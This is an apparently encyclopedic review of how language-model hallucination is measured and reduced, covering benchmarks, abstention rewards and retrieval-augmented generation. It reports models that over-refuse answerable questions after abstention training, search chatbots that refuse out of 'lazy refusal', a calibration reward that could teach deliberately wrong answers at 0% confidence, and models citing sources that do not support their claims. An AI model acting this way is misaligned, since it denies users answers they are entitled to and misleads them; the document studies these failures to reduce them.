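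- Someone who will act on an answer without checking it should look at the share of definite answers that are wrong. This is 13% for Fable and 7% for Carbon.
- A programmer who can test a suggestion in seconds may care most about accuracy, because a wrong suggestion costs little and an abstention is no help.
- A company that answers millions of questions should look at the error rate, which determines how many false statements it sends out.
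- A developer who wants a chatbot to search the web whenever it lacks an answer needs a low hallucination rate, because a model that guesses may never run the search.

Out of 100 questions, Fable gives about 21 more correct answers than Carbon and about seven more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. AA-Omniscience weights correct and wrong answers equally, so Fable ranks first. With a nine-point penalty for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable about −29.

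An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. In the 2025 test, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

### Changes since late 2025

When the benchmark came out, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13. About a year later, Fable scored 67 on the new set of questions.

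| | Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36% | 79% |
| Error rate | 31% | 12% |
| Hallucination rate | 48% | about 57% |
| Net score | 4.8 | 67 |

Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and it has also changed the grading model, but a shift of a few points could not account for a gain of 62. Removing easy questions probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was.

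Fable, Anthropic's best model, failed to answer 21% of the test's questions correctly, compared with 64% for its predecessor, Claude 4.1 Opus, and it made less than half as many false statements. But when Fable fails to give the correct answer, it is still about as likely as Claude 4.1 Opus to give a false one. This does not necessarily mean that the two models are equally prone to give false answers to comparable questions, because the questions Fable missed are probably harder and may include more on which the training text is misleading.

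Google's models changed differently. Gemini 3 Pro answered just over half of the questions correctly and about 40% wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of well over 80%. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model. Carbon is only a few points more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, but it abstains on most of the questions it cannot answer. Guessing can therefore fall sharply without a loss of accuracy, at least across generations of models.

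The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models has also fallen, from 81% for GPT-5 to 50% for GPT-6 Astra. Not every leading model is cautious, though. Opus 5.5 gives slightly more correct answers than Carbon but more than three times as many false ones.

### Model size and reasoning effort

Larger models usually store more facts, so they tend to have higher accuracy, but Jackson and colleagues found that they were not always more reliable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on net score because it guessed less. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with 31% for the larger Claude 4.1 Opus.

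LFM3-1.7B, a model with about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate (8%) in the current ranking. A model this small can store few obscure facts, so it presumably achieves this rate by declining to answer most questions. That may be useful in a program that passes difficult questions to another system, but it doesn't help someone who wants an answer.

These comparisons show that a small model need not fabricate more than a large one, but they cannot isolate the effect of size because companies also train their models differently. Size seems mainly to affect how many questions a model can answer, while training strongly influences whether it fabricates answers to the rest.

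The effect of reasoning is easier to examine, because Artificial Analysis tests the same model at several effort settings. The results differ between models:

| | Accuracy | Net score | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | 77% | 64 | 13% | about 57% |
| Fable 5.2, xhigh | 78% | 65 | 13% | about 59% |
| Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 67 | 12% | about 57% |

More reasoning gave Fable slightly more correct answers and left its hallucination rate about the same. Raising Carbon's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its rate from 4% to 11%. This may be because a model that reasons for longer finds more candidate answers and becomes confident enough to give some of them, including false ones, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

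Longer reasoning helps most when the answer can be worked out from what the model has already learned. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very difficult questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but on the knowledge half Opus 5.5 scored only 58% and GPT-6 Astra only 50%.

### From test questions to ordinary use

The instruction to abstain when unsure probably makes models more cautious on AA-Omniscience than they are in ordinary use. Few people include such an instruction in their questions, and Kim and colleagues found that a similar one greatly reduced confident errors in two small models. The ban on search probably raises error rates, since many chatbots can look answers up in ordinary use. Fable's error rate of 12% is therefore not an estimate of how often it misleads its users.

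The test also consists of single questions, so it does not cover errors that build up over a conversation. It does not measure harm either, because a false answer about the heating value of coal coke counts the same as one about a medicine, and the test involves no user who might notice the mistake or act on it.

Automatic grading adds some uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. The current grader is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Both graders can only compare an answer with the reference answer, so a correct answer may count as a hallucination if the reference is out of date.

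Grading errors matter most for models with very low rates. Argon's 4% corresponds to only about 60 wrong answers out of 3,000 questions. If the grader had mistaken 30 abstentions for wrong answers, or the reverse, the rate would change by about two percentage points. The same error would hardly affect Fable's score.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

AA-Omniscience tests factuality, so its ranking may not show which model is most faithful when it summarises a contract or a medical record.

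Harvey LAB-AA is a benchmark for faithfulness in legal work. Artificial Analysis runs it with Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. It has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. In each task, the model reads a set of case documents, with no internet access, and writes a document such as a memo or a summary of a deposition (a witness's sworn testimony before trial). Three language models grade the work against 44 to 90 criteria.

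A separate check looks for hallucinations in two steps. One model lists statements that may contradict the documents, cite content that is not in them, or make unsupported specific claims about the case. A second model then challenges each item and discards those it judges unfounded. A single serious hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Artificial Analysis and Harvey introduced this rule after human experts in Harvey's studies said hallucinations were a main reason they preferred one thorough response over another.

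The check covers statements about the case documents but not citations of statutes or earlier court decisions. This is an important gap for lawyers, because a model could invent a precedent without losing points for hallucination. The average number of hallucinations per task also leaves out tasks that the model abandoned, so a model that abandons the hardest cases could look more faithful on that measure, although it scores zero for those tasks in the main ranking.

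GDP.pdf, a benchmark by Surge AI, tests a wider range of work with documents. It has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. Artificial Analysis gives the model the full text and runs each task five times. Each task has about 13 criteria on average, and the main score is the share of attempts that meet all of them.

The highest score in October 2026 was 33%, by Muse Wonder Full. The other two thirds of its answers did not necessarily contain fabrications, because a missing detail also counts as a failure and an answer must meet all 13 criteria to pass. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 in only about a third of its attempts. The grader does not have the source document, so it can also miss an invented statement that none of the criteria cover.

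Muse Wonder Full led GDP.pdf while Opus 5.5 led AA-Omniscience. Such differences make sense because a model with little stored knowledge can still read accurately, while one with a lot may add true facts that the document does not contain. Abstaining protects a model's score on AA-Omniscience, but a summary that leaves out half of a contract fails even if every sentence is faithful.

### OpenAI's internal hallucination rate

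Developers also publish results from their own tests, which outsiders usually cannot repeat. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a rate of 4.2% for the model on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures changed twice within about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. The first copies, from the afternoon of 3 September, listed rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from 5:20 p.m. listed 2% for Astra and 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the following evening, both rates had returned to their original values.

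OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. It said it had made corrections so that the figures would be its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, but wanted companies that revise a score to report what they had changed in the test.

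A change of a few percentage points is large when the measured fabrication rate is only 4.2%. The number of questions in the test helps show whether chance could explain the change. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so a second run could easily give 2%. With 1,000 questions, it is only about 0.6 points, and a fall to 2% would suggest a cause other than chance.

OpenAI did not publish that number. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

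It is also unclear what OpenAI counted as a hallucination. The announcement lists the benchmark under alignment, next to tests of whether the model stays within its permissions. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI says that Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities in an evaluation of "capability hallucinations". The ratio of 12.2% to 4.2% is also about three, so the two passages may describe the same test, though OpenAI does not say so. If they do, the 4.2% measures false claims about the model's own abilities, such as saying that it can open a file when it cannot. The figure would then be little evidence of how often Astra invents dates or citations, and it would not conflict with the model's 50% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

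## Experiments on training models to admit uncertainty

Carbon guesses far less than Gemini 3 Pro did, but benchmark scores cannot show which part of its training made the difference. To study this more directly, researchers have trained small open models with different rewards and counted how often each version is right, is wrong or abstains.

### How a reward can favour abstention

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One round has four steps:

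1. The training software gives the model a question with a known answer and samples several responses.
2. A grader, usually another language model or a simple matching program, labels each response as right, wrong or an abstention.
3. The software converts the labels into rewards.
4. It compares each reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model's parameters to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

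Suppose a model answers a question about an obscure birthday four times, giving three wrong dates and one "I don't know". A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so all four responses score −1. Because none scores above average, the model learns nothing from the question. On easier questions, where some responses are right, an abstention scores below average and becomes less likely, until after many rounds the model stops abstaining.

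A three-way reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The same four responses now average −0.75, so training makes "I don't know" more likely and the wrong dates less likely. In a group with more right answers than wrong ones, the average is positive, so the abstention becomes less likely. With a one-point penalty, the reward therefore favours abstaining on questions where more than 50% of the model's answers are wrong.

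In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows Llama's average results without retrieved documents, as shares of all questions.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
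| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

R-Tuning, an earlier method, trains a model to output "I don't know" for questions it has repeatedly failed, in this case those it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. It reduced errors but lost over a third of the right answers. TruthRL's three-way reward removed more errors and lost only about one right answer per hundred questions. Three other training methods that Wei and colleagues tested also left more errors than TruthRL did. Qwen's accuracy fell further under TruthRL, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its error rate fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

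When Llama could read retrieved documents, training raised its accuracy on CRAG from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut its error rate from 43.5% to 19.4%. Training with the right-or-wrong reward instead gave higher accuracy, 60.3%, but twice as many errors.

Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the reward for abstaining. In the same test, awarding half a point for each abstention raised the abstention rate from 24% to 34%. Errors fell to 15.8%, but accuracy also fell, to 50.5%. Deducting half a point had the opposite effect and raised errors to 26.9%. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a similar fixed reward to control abstention, but lets the model stop partway through its reasoning. This could save computation on questions the model is unlikely to solve.

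### Rewarding accurate confidence

A three-way reward builds one threshold into the model. The alternative is to train the model to answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right, so that the operator or user can choose the threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

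$$R = c-(q-c)^2 .$$

The first term rewards a right answer. The second is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting that penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. A wrong answer given at 90% confidence loses $0.9^2=0.81$ points, over three times as much as one given at 50%.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
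| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Under this rule, overstating confidence lowers the model's average score. If the model is right half the time on some type of question, it averages 0.09 points by stating 90% confidence and 0.25 by stating 50%. A model that is right with probability $p$ gets its highest average score, $p^2$, by stating $p$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

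The first term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers at 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods of this kind risk teaching models to do so.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions they left out one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

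| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA gap | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the gap on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from RLCR's reward, since instructing the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its own uncertainty reduced its gap only from 37 points to 34.

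The RLCR model still got 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrong. It improved by marking doubtful answers as doubtful, which helps only if the interface displays the confidence or the operator withholds answers below some cut-off. Kalai and colleagues object on similar grounds to measuring hallucination by calibration error, because a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

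Calibration was also much weaker on the other question sets. A gap of 21 points could mean that answers given at 80% confidence are right only about 60% of the time. The RLCR-trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question. An operator who sets a 90% confidence cut-off for medical questions would therefore need to check how often the answers above it are correct.

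### Refusing questions the model can answer

Over-refusal, which means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly, is the main risk of rewarding abstention. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found more of it than Wei and colleagues had when they re-ran the three-way reward. They trained the same two models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and also tested them on other subjects, including the biomedical questions of BioASQ. These are the results for Llama:

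| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions, right | Natural Questions, wrong | BioASQ, right | BioASQ, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% |

On BioASQ, the three-way reward reduced wrong answers by about 40 per hundred questions and right answers by about 17. Qwen abstained even more often, on 83% of Natural Questions, and its accuracy fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

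Gao and colleagues attribute this to an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions score above average. The model can therefore drift towards abstaining before it has learned to find the right answers. If it ends up abstaining in every response in a group, all the rewards are equal and it stops learning.

To avoid the trap, KARL sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. If any response in the group is right, an abstention scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, it scores +1. In the first stage of training, part of the data carries a right-or-wrong reward, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain on the rest.

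KARL recovered many of the lost answers, but it treats a question as answerable even if the model usually gets it wrong. A model with a 20% chance of being right will produce at least one right answer in a group of eight about 83% of the time, and KARL will then discourage it from abstaining. This may be why KARL made more errors than the three-way reward. On Natural Questions, KARL gave about eight more right answers per hundred and five more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about 1.5 times the benefit of a right one. On BioASQ, the limit is about 3.4 times.

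Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, describe a more extreme failure, in which a model almost stops answering and training can do little to make it start again. Developers usually include a term in training that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this pull weakens along with the reward signal. Che and colleagues prove that both shrink in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand.

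The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. They tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 100% to less than 1%. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model continued to answer the easy ones. The pressure to refuse hard questions had therefore spread to easy questions, probably because a model does not adjust its willingness to answer separately for each question. A 7-billion-parameter version also almost entirely stopped answering within ten steps. It stayed that way for about 6,000 more steps and then partly recovered, though this was a single run.

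Raising the penalty for errors may not have the intended effect either. The popular training method GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer therefore gets a value of −2.65 whether the penalty was one point or nine. A right answer in its place would get +2.65. Once answers have become rare, training thus favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer chose a nine-point penalty to set the threshold at 90%.

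Che and colleagues say their findings don't contradict TruthRL's success. TruthRL used a one-point penalty, for which the intended threshold is 50% anyway, and they suggest that with retrieved documents its models could probably answer enough questions to avoid the collapse. That explanation fits the results without documents less well. Llama answered only 43% of CRAG questions correctly when it attempted nearly all of them, so answering every question would have lost points on average there too. The conditions for a collapse may be narrower than the theory suggests, and Che and colleagues designed their question mixtures to meet them.

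Their remedy resembles RLCR. The model answers every question in training and learns to estimate its confidence, and the operator applies a cut-off only when the model is in use. In the 1.5B model, this method raised the share of questions above the cut-off from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose as well. However, the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so they did not test whether the method would work as well when the model states its confidence in words.

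Chatbots that search the web can also over-refuse because a refusal takes much less work than a search with several steps. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal". Its method lowers the reward for refusing when the model refuses too often during training, and raises it when the model refuses too rarely.

### New subjects, long answers and bare refusals

Abstention training can fail on subjects it did not cover. In the TruthRL experiments, R-Tuning made Llama abstain on 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy dropped from 83.0% to 2.4%. The three-way reward instead raised accuracy slightly, to 84.6%, and reduced errors from 16.3% to 12.7%, although the training had included no mathematics. One difference is that R-Tuning fixes its list of "unknown" questions before training and trains the model to imitate refusals on them, whereas reinforcement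 learning keeps comparing refusals with the model's current answers.

KARL also did well on a different format, the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge. Llama's accuracy fell only from 81.7% to 80.0% with KARL, while it fell to 71.9% with the three-way reward. Training on one set of questions can therefore teach caution that works on others, but the number of right answers lost varies widely with the method and the subject.

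The lack of evidence on long answers is a larger gap. All the experiments described so far used questions with short answers that a grader could mark right or wrong. A biography or a medical explanation may contain 30 claims, of which 27 are right. Labelling the whole text as wrong would teach the model to refuse the request, and labelling it as right would reward the three errors. A single confidence figure is not much better, because the reader still cannot tell which claims to check. Researchers could grade and reward each claim separately, but the results for short answers do not show how well that would work.

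A bare refusal is also less useful than a request for the missing information, such as the day of travel when someone asks for a train time. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on questions that cannot be answered from the information given. The reward depended both on abstaining and on correctly identifying what was missing. The model improved at both and continued to perform well on answerable questions. This approach suits incomplete questions better than obscure ones, because when a chatbot is asked for a stranger's birthday, the only missing information is the birthday itself.

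### The open-rubric experiment

Even a method that avoids all these problems may rank poorly on a leaderboard. A developer who used the three-way reward for Llama would report lower accuracy than one who used the right-or-wrong reward. Kalai and colleagues tested whether changing the scoring could remove this obstacle. They used an *open rubric*, meaning that the question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions.

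Their experiment involved no training. In February 2026 they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of the time. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. OpenAI's instructions for repeating the experiment, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.

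The researchers also applied a simple consistency check to each model. The model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. The software returned the first answer if they agreed and "I don't know" otherwise. Each cell in the table shows the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
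| Rubric not stated, no penalty | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Rubric not stated, 1-point penalty | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| Rubric stated, no penalty | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Rubric stated, 1-point penalty | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first row shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The error rate is the difference between the first two rows, and it fell from about 28% of questions to 9% for Gemini and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. With the check, Gemini gave about 10 fewer right answers and about 19 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, but a leaderboard that counts only accuracy would show only a ten-point drop.

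For the open rubric, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating how much credit an abstention would earn. The credit was 0%, 50%, 75% or 90%, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error. With the rubric stated, the check raised the score of every model at every penalty.

At zero penalty, the researchers changed the procedure. When the model's two answers disagreed, the software asked it to choose the better one instead of abstaining. The improvement in that row therefore shows that a second attempt raises accuracy slightly, but not that abstaining has no downside. The check also requires two answers and a comparison for every question, and it cannot catch an error that the model makes both times.

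Stating the rubric helped even without the check. With a one-point penalty, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. In all cases but one, the models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, so they can adjust their caution to some extent without further training.

However, the models did not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. They kept answering when they were less likely to be right than the rubric required, even though the question stated the penalty for an error.

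Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use, because people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question. An operator could put one in the system instructions, but no single threshold suits every question. They point out that a wrong expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. A chatbot would have to infer from the question how serious an error would be. They suggest testing this with unstated penalties that vary with the context, although they expect the different harms to be difficult to assess.

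## Experiments on answering from retrieved documents

A model that has learned to abstain makes fewer false statements, but it still cannot answer the questions it declines. Retrieval-augmented generation adds search results to the model's input to supply the missing facts. This should help most with obscure facts, if a suitable document exists, the search finds it and the model uses it properly.

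### From document to cited answer

Imagine a shop whose chatbot answers from a folder of company documents. A customer asks whether she can return a coat that she received as a gift 40 days ago. A typical system produces its answer in five steps, and an error can enter at each one:

1. The software splits the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, usually long before anyone asks a question. A careless split can put a rule in one passage and its exceptions in another.
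2. It searches for passages that resemble the question. If the folder contains nothing about returns, or describes them in very different words, the search finds no relevant passage.
3. A slower and more accurate model often compares each of the best candidates with the question and ranks them. An outdated or false page can come out on top.
4. The language model receives the top few passages with the question and generates an answer. It may ignore a passage or add something that none of them contain.
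5. The model, or a separate program, attaches citations to the sentences. A citation may point to a real page that does not support its sentence.

The search in step 2 relies on an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software usually compares the question's vector $q$ with a passage's vector $d$ by the angle between them:

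$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. It measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether the passage is true or current. If the shop's folder contains this year's policy, with a 30-day limit, and an old one with a 60-day limit, both will be almost equally similar to the customer's question, and the old one could easily rank first.

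Suppose the search works perfectly and ranks the current policy first. The policy allows customers to return unworn items within 30 days of delivery. The chatbot replies that the limit is 30 days but that gifts have an extended limit of 60 days, so the customer can return the coat. It cites the policy after both statements, although the policy does not mention gifts.

The exception probably comes from the model's training text, since many real shops give people longer to return presents. Retrieved passages change the probabilities of the next words, but the model can still add claims that the passages don't contain. Improving the search would not prevent this error, because the search had already found the right document. The citation also makes the error harder to spot, because it links to a genuine policy page, and a customer has to read the whole page to find that it has no rule about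 gifts.

The overall error rate depends on both the search and the model. If $r$ is the probability that the search finds the necessary passage, then

$$P(\text{wrong})=r\,P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{found})+(1-r)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{not found}).$$

For example, a system might find the passage for 90% of questions, and answer wrongly 5% of the time with the passage and 60% of the time without it. Its overall error rate would be 10.5%, and more than half of the errors would come from the 10% of questions where the search failed. If the model usually abstained on those questions, and answered only 10% of them wrongly, the overall rate would fall to 5.5% with no change to the search.

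### How HalluHard checks a citation

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested how well leading models support their statements with sources, both with and without web search. Their benchmark has 950 starting questions: 250 about law, 250 about research papers, 250 about medical guidelines and 200 about programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier Stanford study of commercial legal research tools. Half of the research questions are about papers with more than 1,000 citations, and the other half are about papers with 5 to 30.

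Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the starting question and then two follow-up questions. A second language model, playing the user, reads the conversation so far and writes each follow-up. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim where the claim appears.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 starting questions each for law, research and medicine. A language model extracted claims with their citations from each answer, and the researchers sampled five per answer, or up to 1,500 per model in each subject. The grader then searched the web for each source, downloaded the full text where it could, including PDFs, and selected the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. It applied two tests:

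- The reference must exist, and every detail given about it, such as the year or page number, must be correct.
- The source must fully support the claim.

A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In one example, a chatbot states that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the right paper. The claim still fails on content because, according to the paper, the benchmark's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

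Under these strict rules, a true statement fails if it cites the wrong page number, and so does a statement that its source supports only in part. A false statement passes if it accurately repeats the web page it cites. The resulting rates therefore measure how often a model fails to back up its claims, which is more often than it says something false.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so Fan and colleagues graded each one as a whole. An answer fails if it tries to install or import a nonexistent package, calls a nonexistent function, or passes a function an invented argument. The hallucination rate for programming is therefore a share of answers, while for the other subjects it is a share of checked claims.

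The grader is a retrieval system, so it can miss the passage that supports a claim. To test it, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took them about ten hours. The grader agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content judgements, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% respectively. The older method SAFE, which reads only the snippets on a search results page, agreed with the students on 81.8% of the content judgements. Reading full texts helps, but the grader still disagrees with people on about one content judgement in eight, so its scores cannot show which model is better when the difference is only a few points.

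### Results with and without search

Without search, the average hallucination rate ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test. Larger models hallucinated less than smaller ones from the same company. Fan and colleagues could compare only two models with and without search, because the grader could not open the links that Google's search service returned for Gemini, and the open-weight models had no built-in search. Both models date from late 2025 and have since had several successors.

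| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* lists both models' rates with search as about 30%, but that is accurate only for Opus.

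Other changes to the models had smaller effects than search. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's non-reasoning model fell by 13 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and turning on reasoning in GPT-5.2 lowered it by another 5. Adding search then lowered it by almost 16. More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reason for longer also tend to write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to make a mistake.

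The hallucination rate was higher with search in two cases. Opus went from 25.7% to 29.0% in programming, and GPT-5.2-thinking went from 33.5% to 35.6% in law. Both increases are small enough to be chance. The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points in programming and 1.8 in law if we treat all the answers or claims as independent, and the true uncertainty is larger because answers in the same conversation resemble each other. For Opus, the increase amounts to 20 more faulty answers out of 600, 13 of them in Elixir, one of the less widely used of the four programming languages.

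Search could still do some harm in such cases. A model might find documentation for the wrong version of a package, for example, or cite a web page that only summarises a judgment. But the two models show opposite patterns, so the results do not suggest that search is generally bad for code or for law. Search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate in programming and lowered Opus's by about 12 points in law.

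### Is search the main cure or the main source?

The evidence that search reduces hallucination is strongest for short factual questions. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. That is close to the maximum, since about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 without search answered only about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly. The two runs differed in other ways, but search probably explains most of the gap.

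The argument against search is that it replaces invented sources with real ones that don't support the claim. The results for research questions allow a rough test, because Fan and colleagues published both the share of claims with a faulty reference and the total share of hallucinated claims. Subtracting the first from the second gives the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but misreport its content.

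| Research questions, share of checked claims | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reference | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Correct reference, unsupported content | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| Passed both tests | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |

Search eliminated most faulty references for both Opus and GPT-5.2-thinking. It also halved the share of Opus's claims that misreported a real source, but this share hardly changed for GPT-5.2-thinking. With search, about half of GPT-5.2-thinking's correct references and about a quarter of Opus's were to sources that did not support the claim.

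The difference may come from the sources the models used. GPT-5.2-thinking retrieved research papers more often, while Opus cited more encyclopedic pages. Research papers are normally better sources than encyclopedias, but many are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. GPT-5.2-thinking may therefore have cited papers after retrieving little more than their abstracts.

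With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinated claims about research fell from 75 to 53 per hundred, but the share of them that cited a real source rose from 63% to 88%. Anyone who examines the errors of a chatbot with search will therefore find mostly misused sources and might blame the search, which helps explain why people can disagree about it. Misreading is the main error left after search has removed many of the others, and HalluHard gives no reason to think that turning search off would help.

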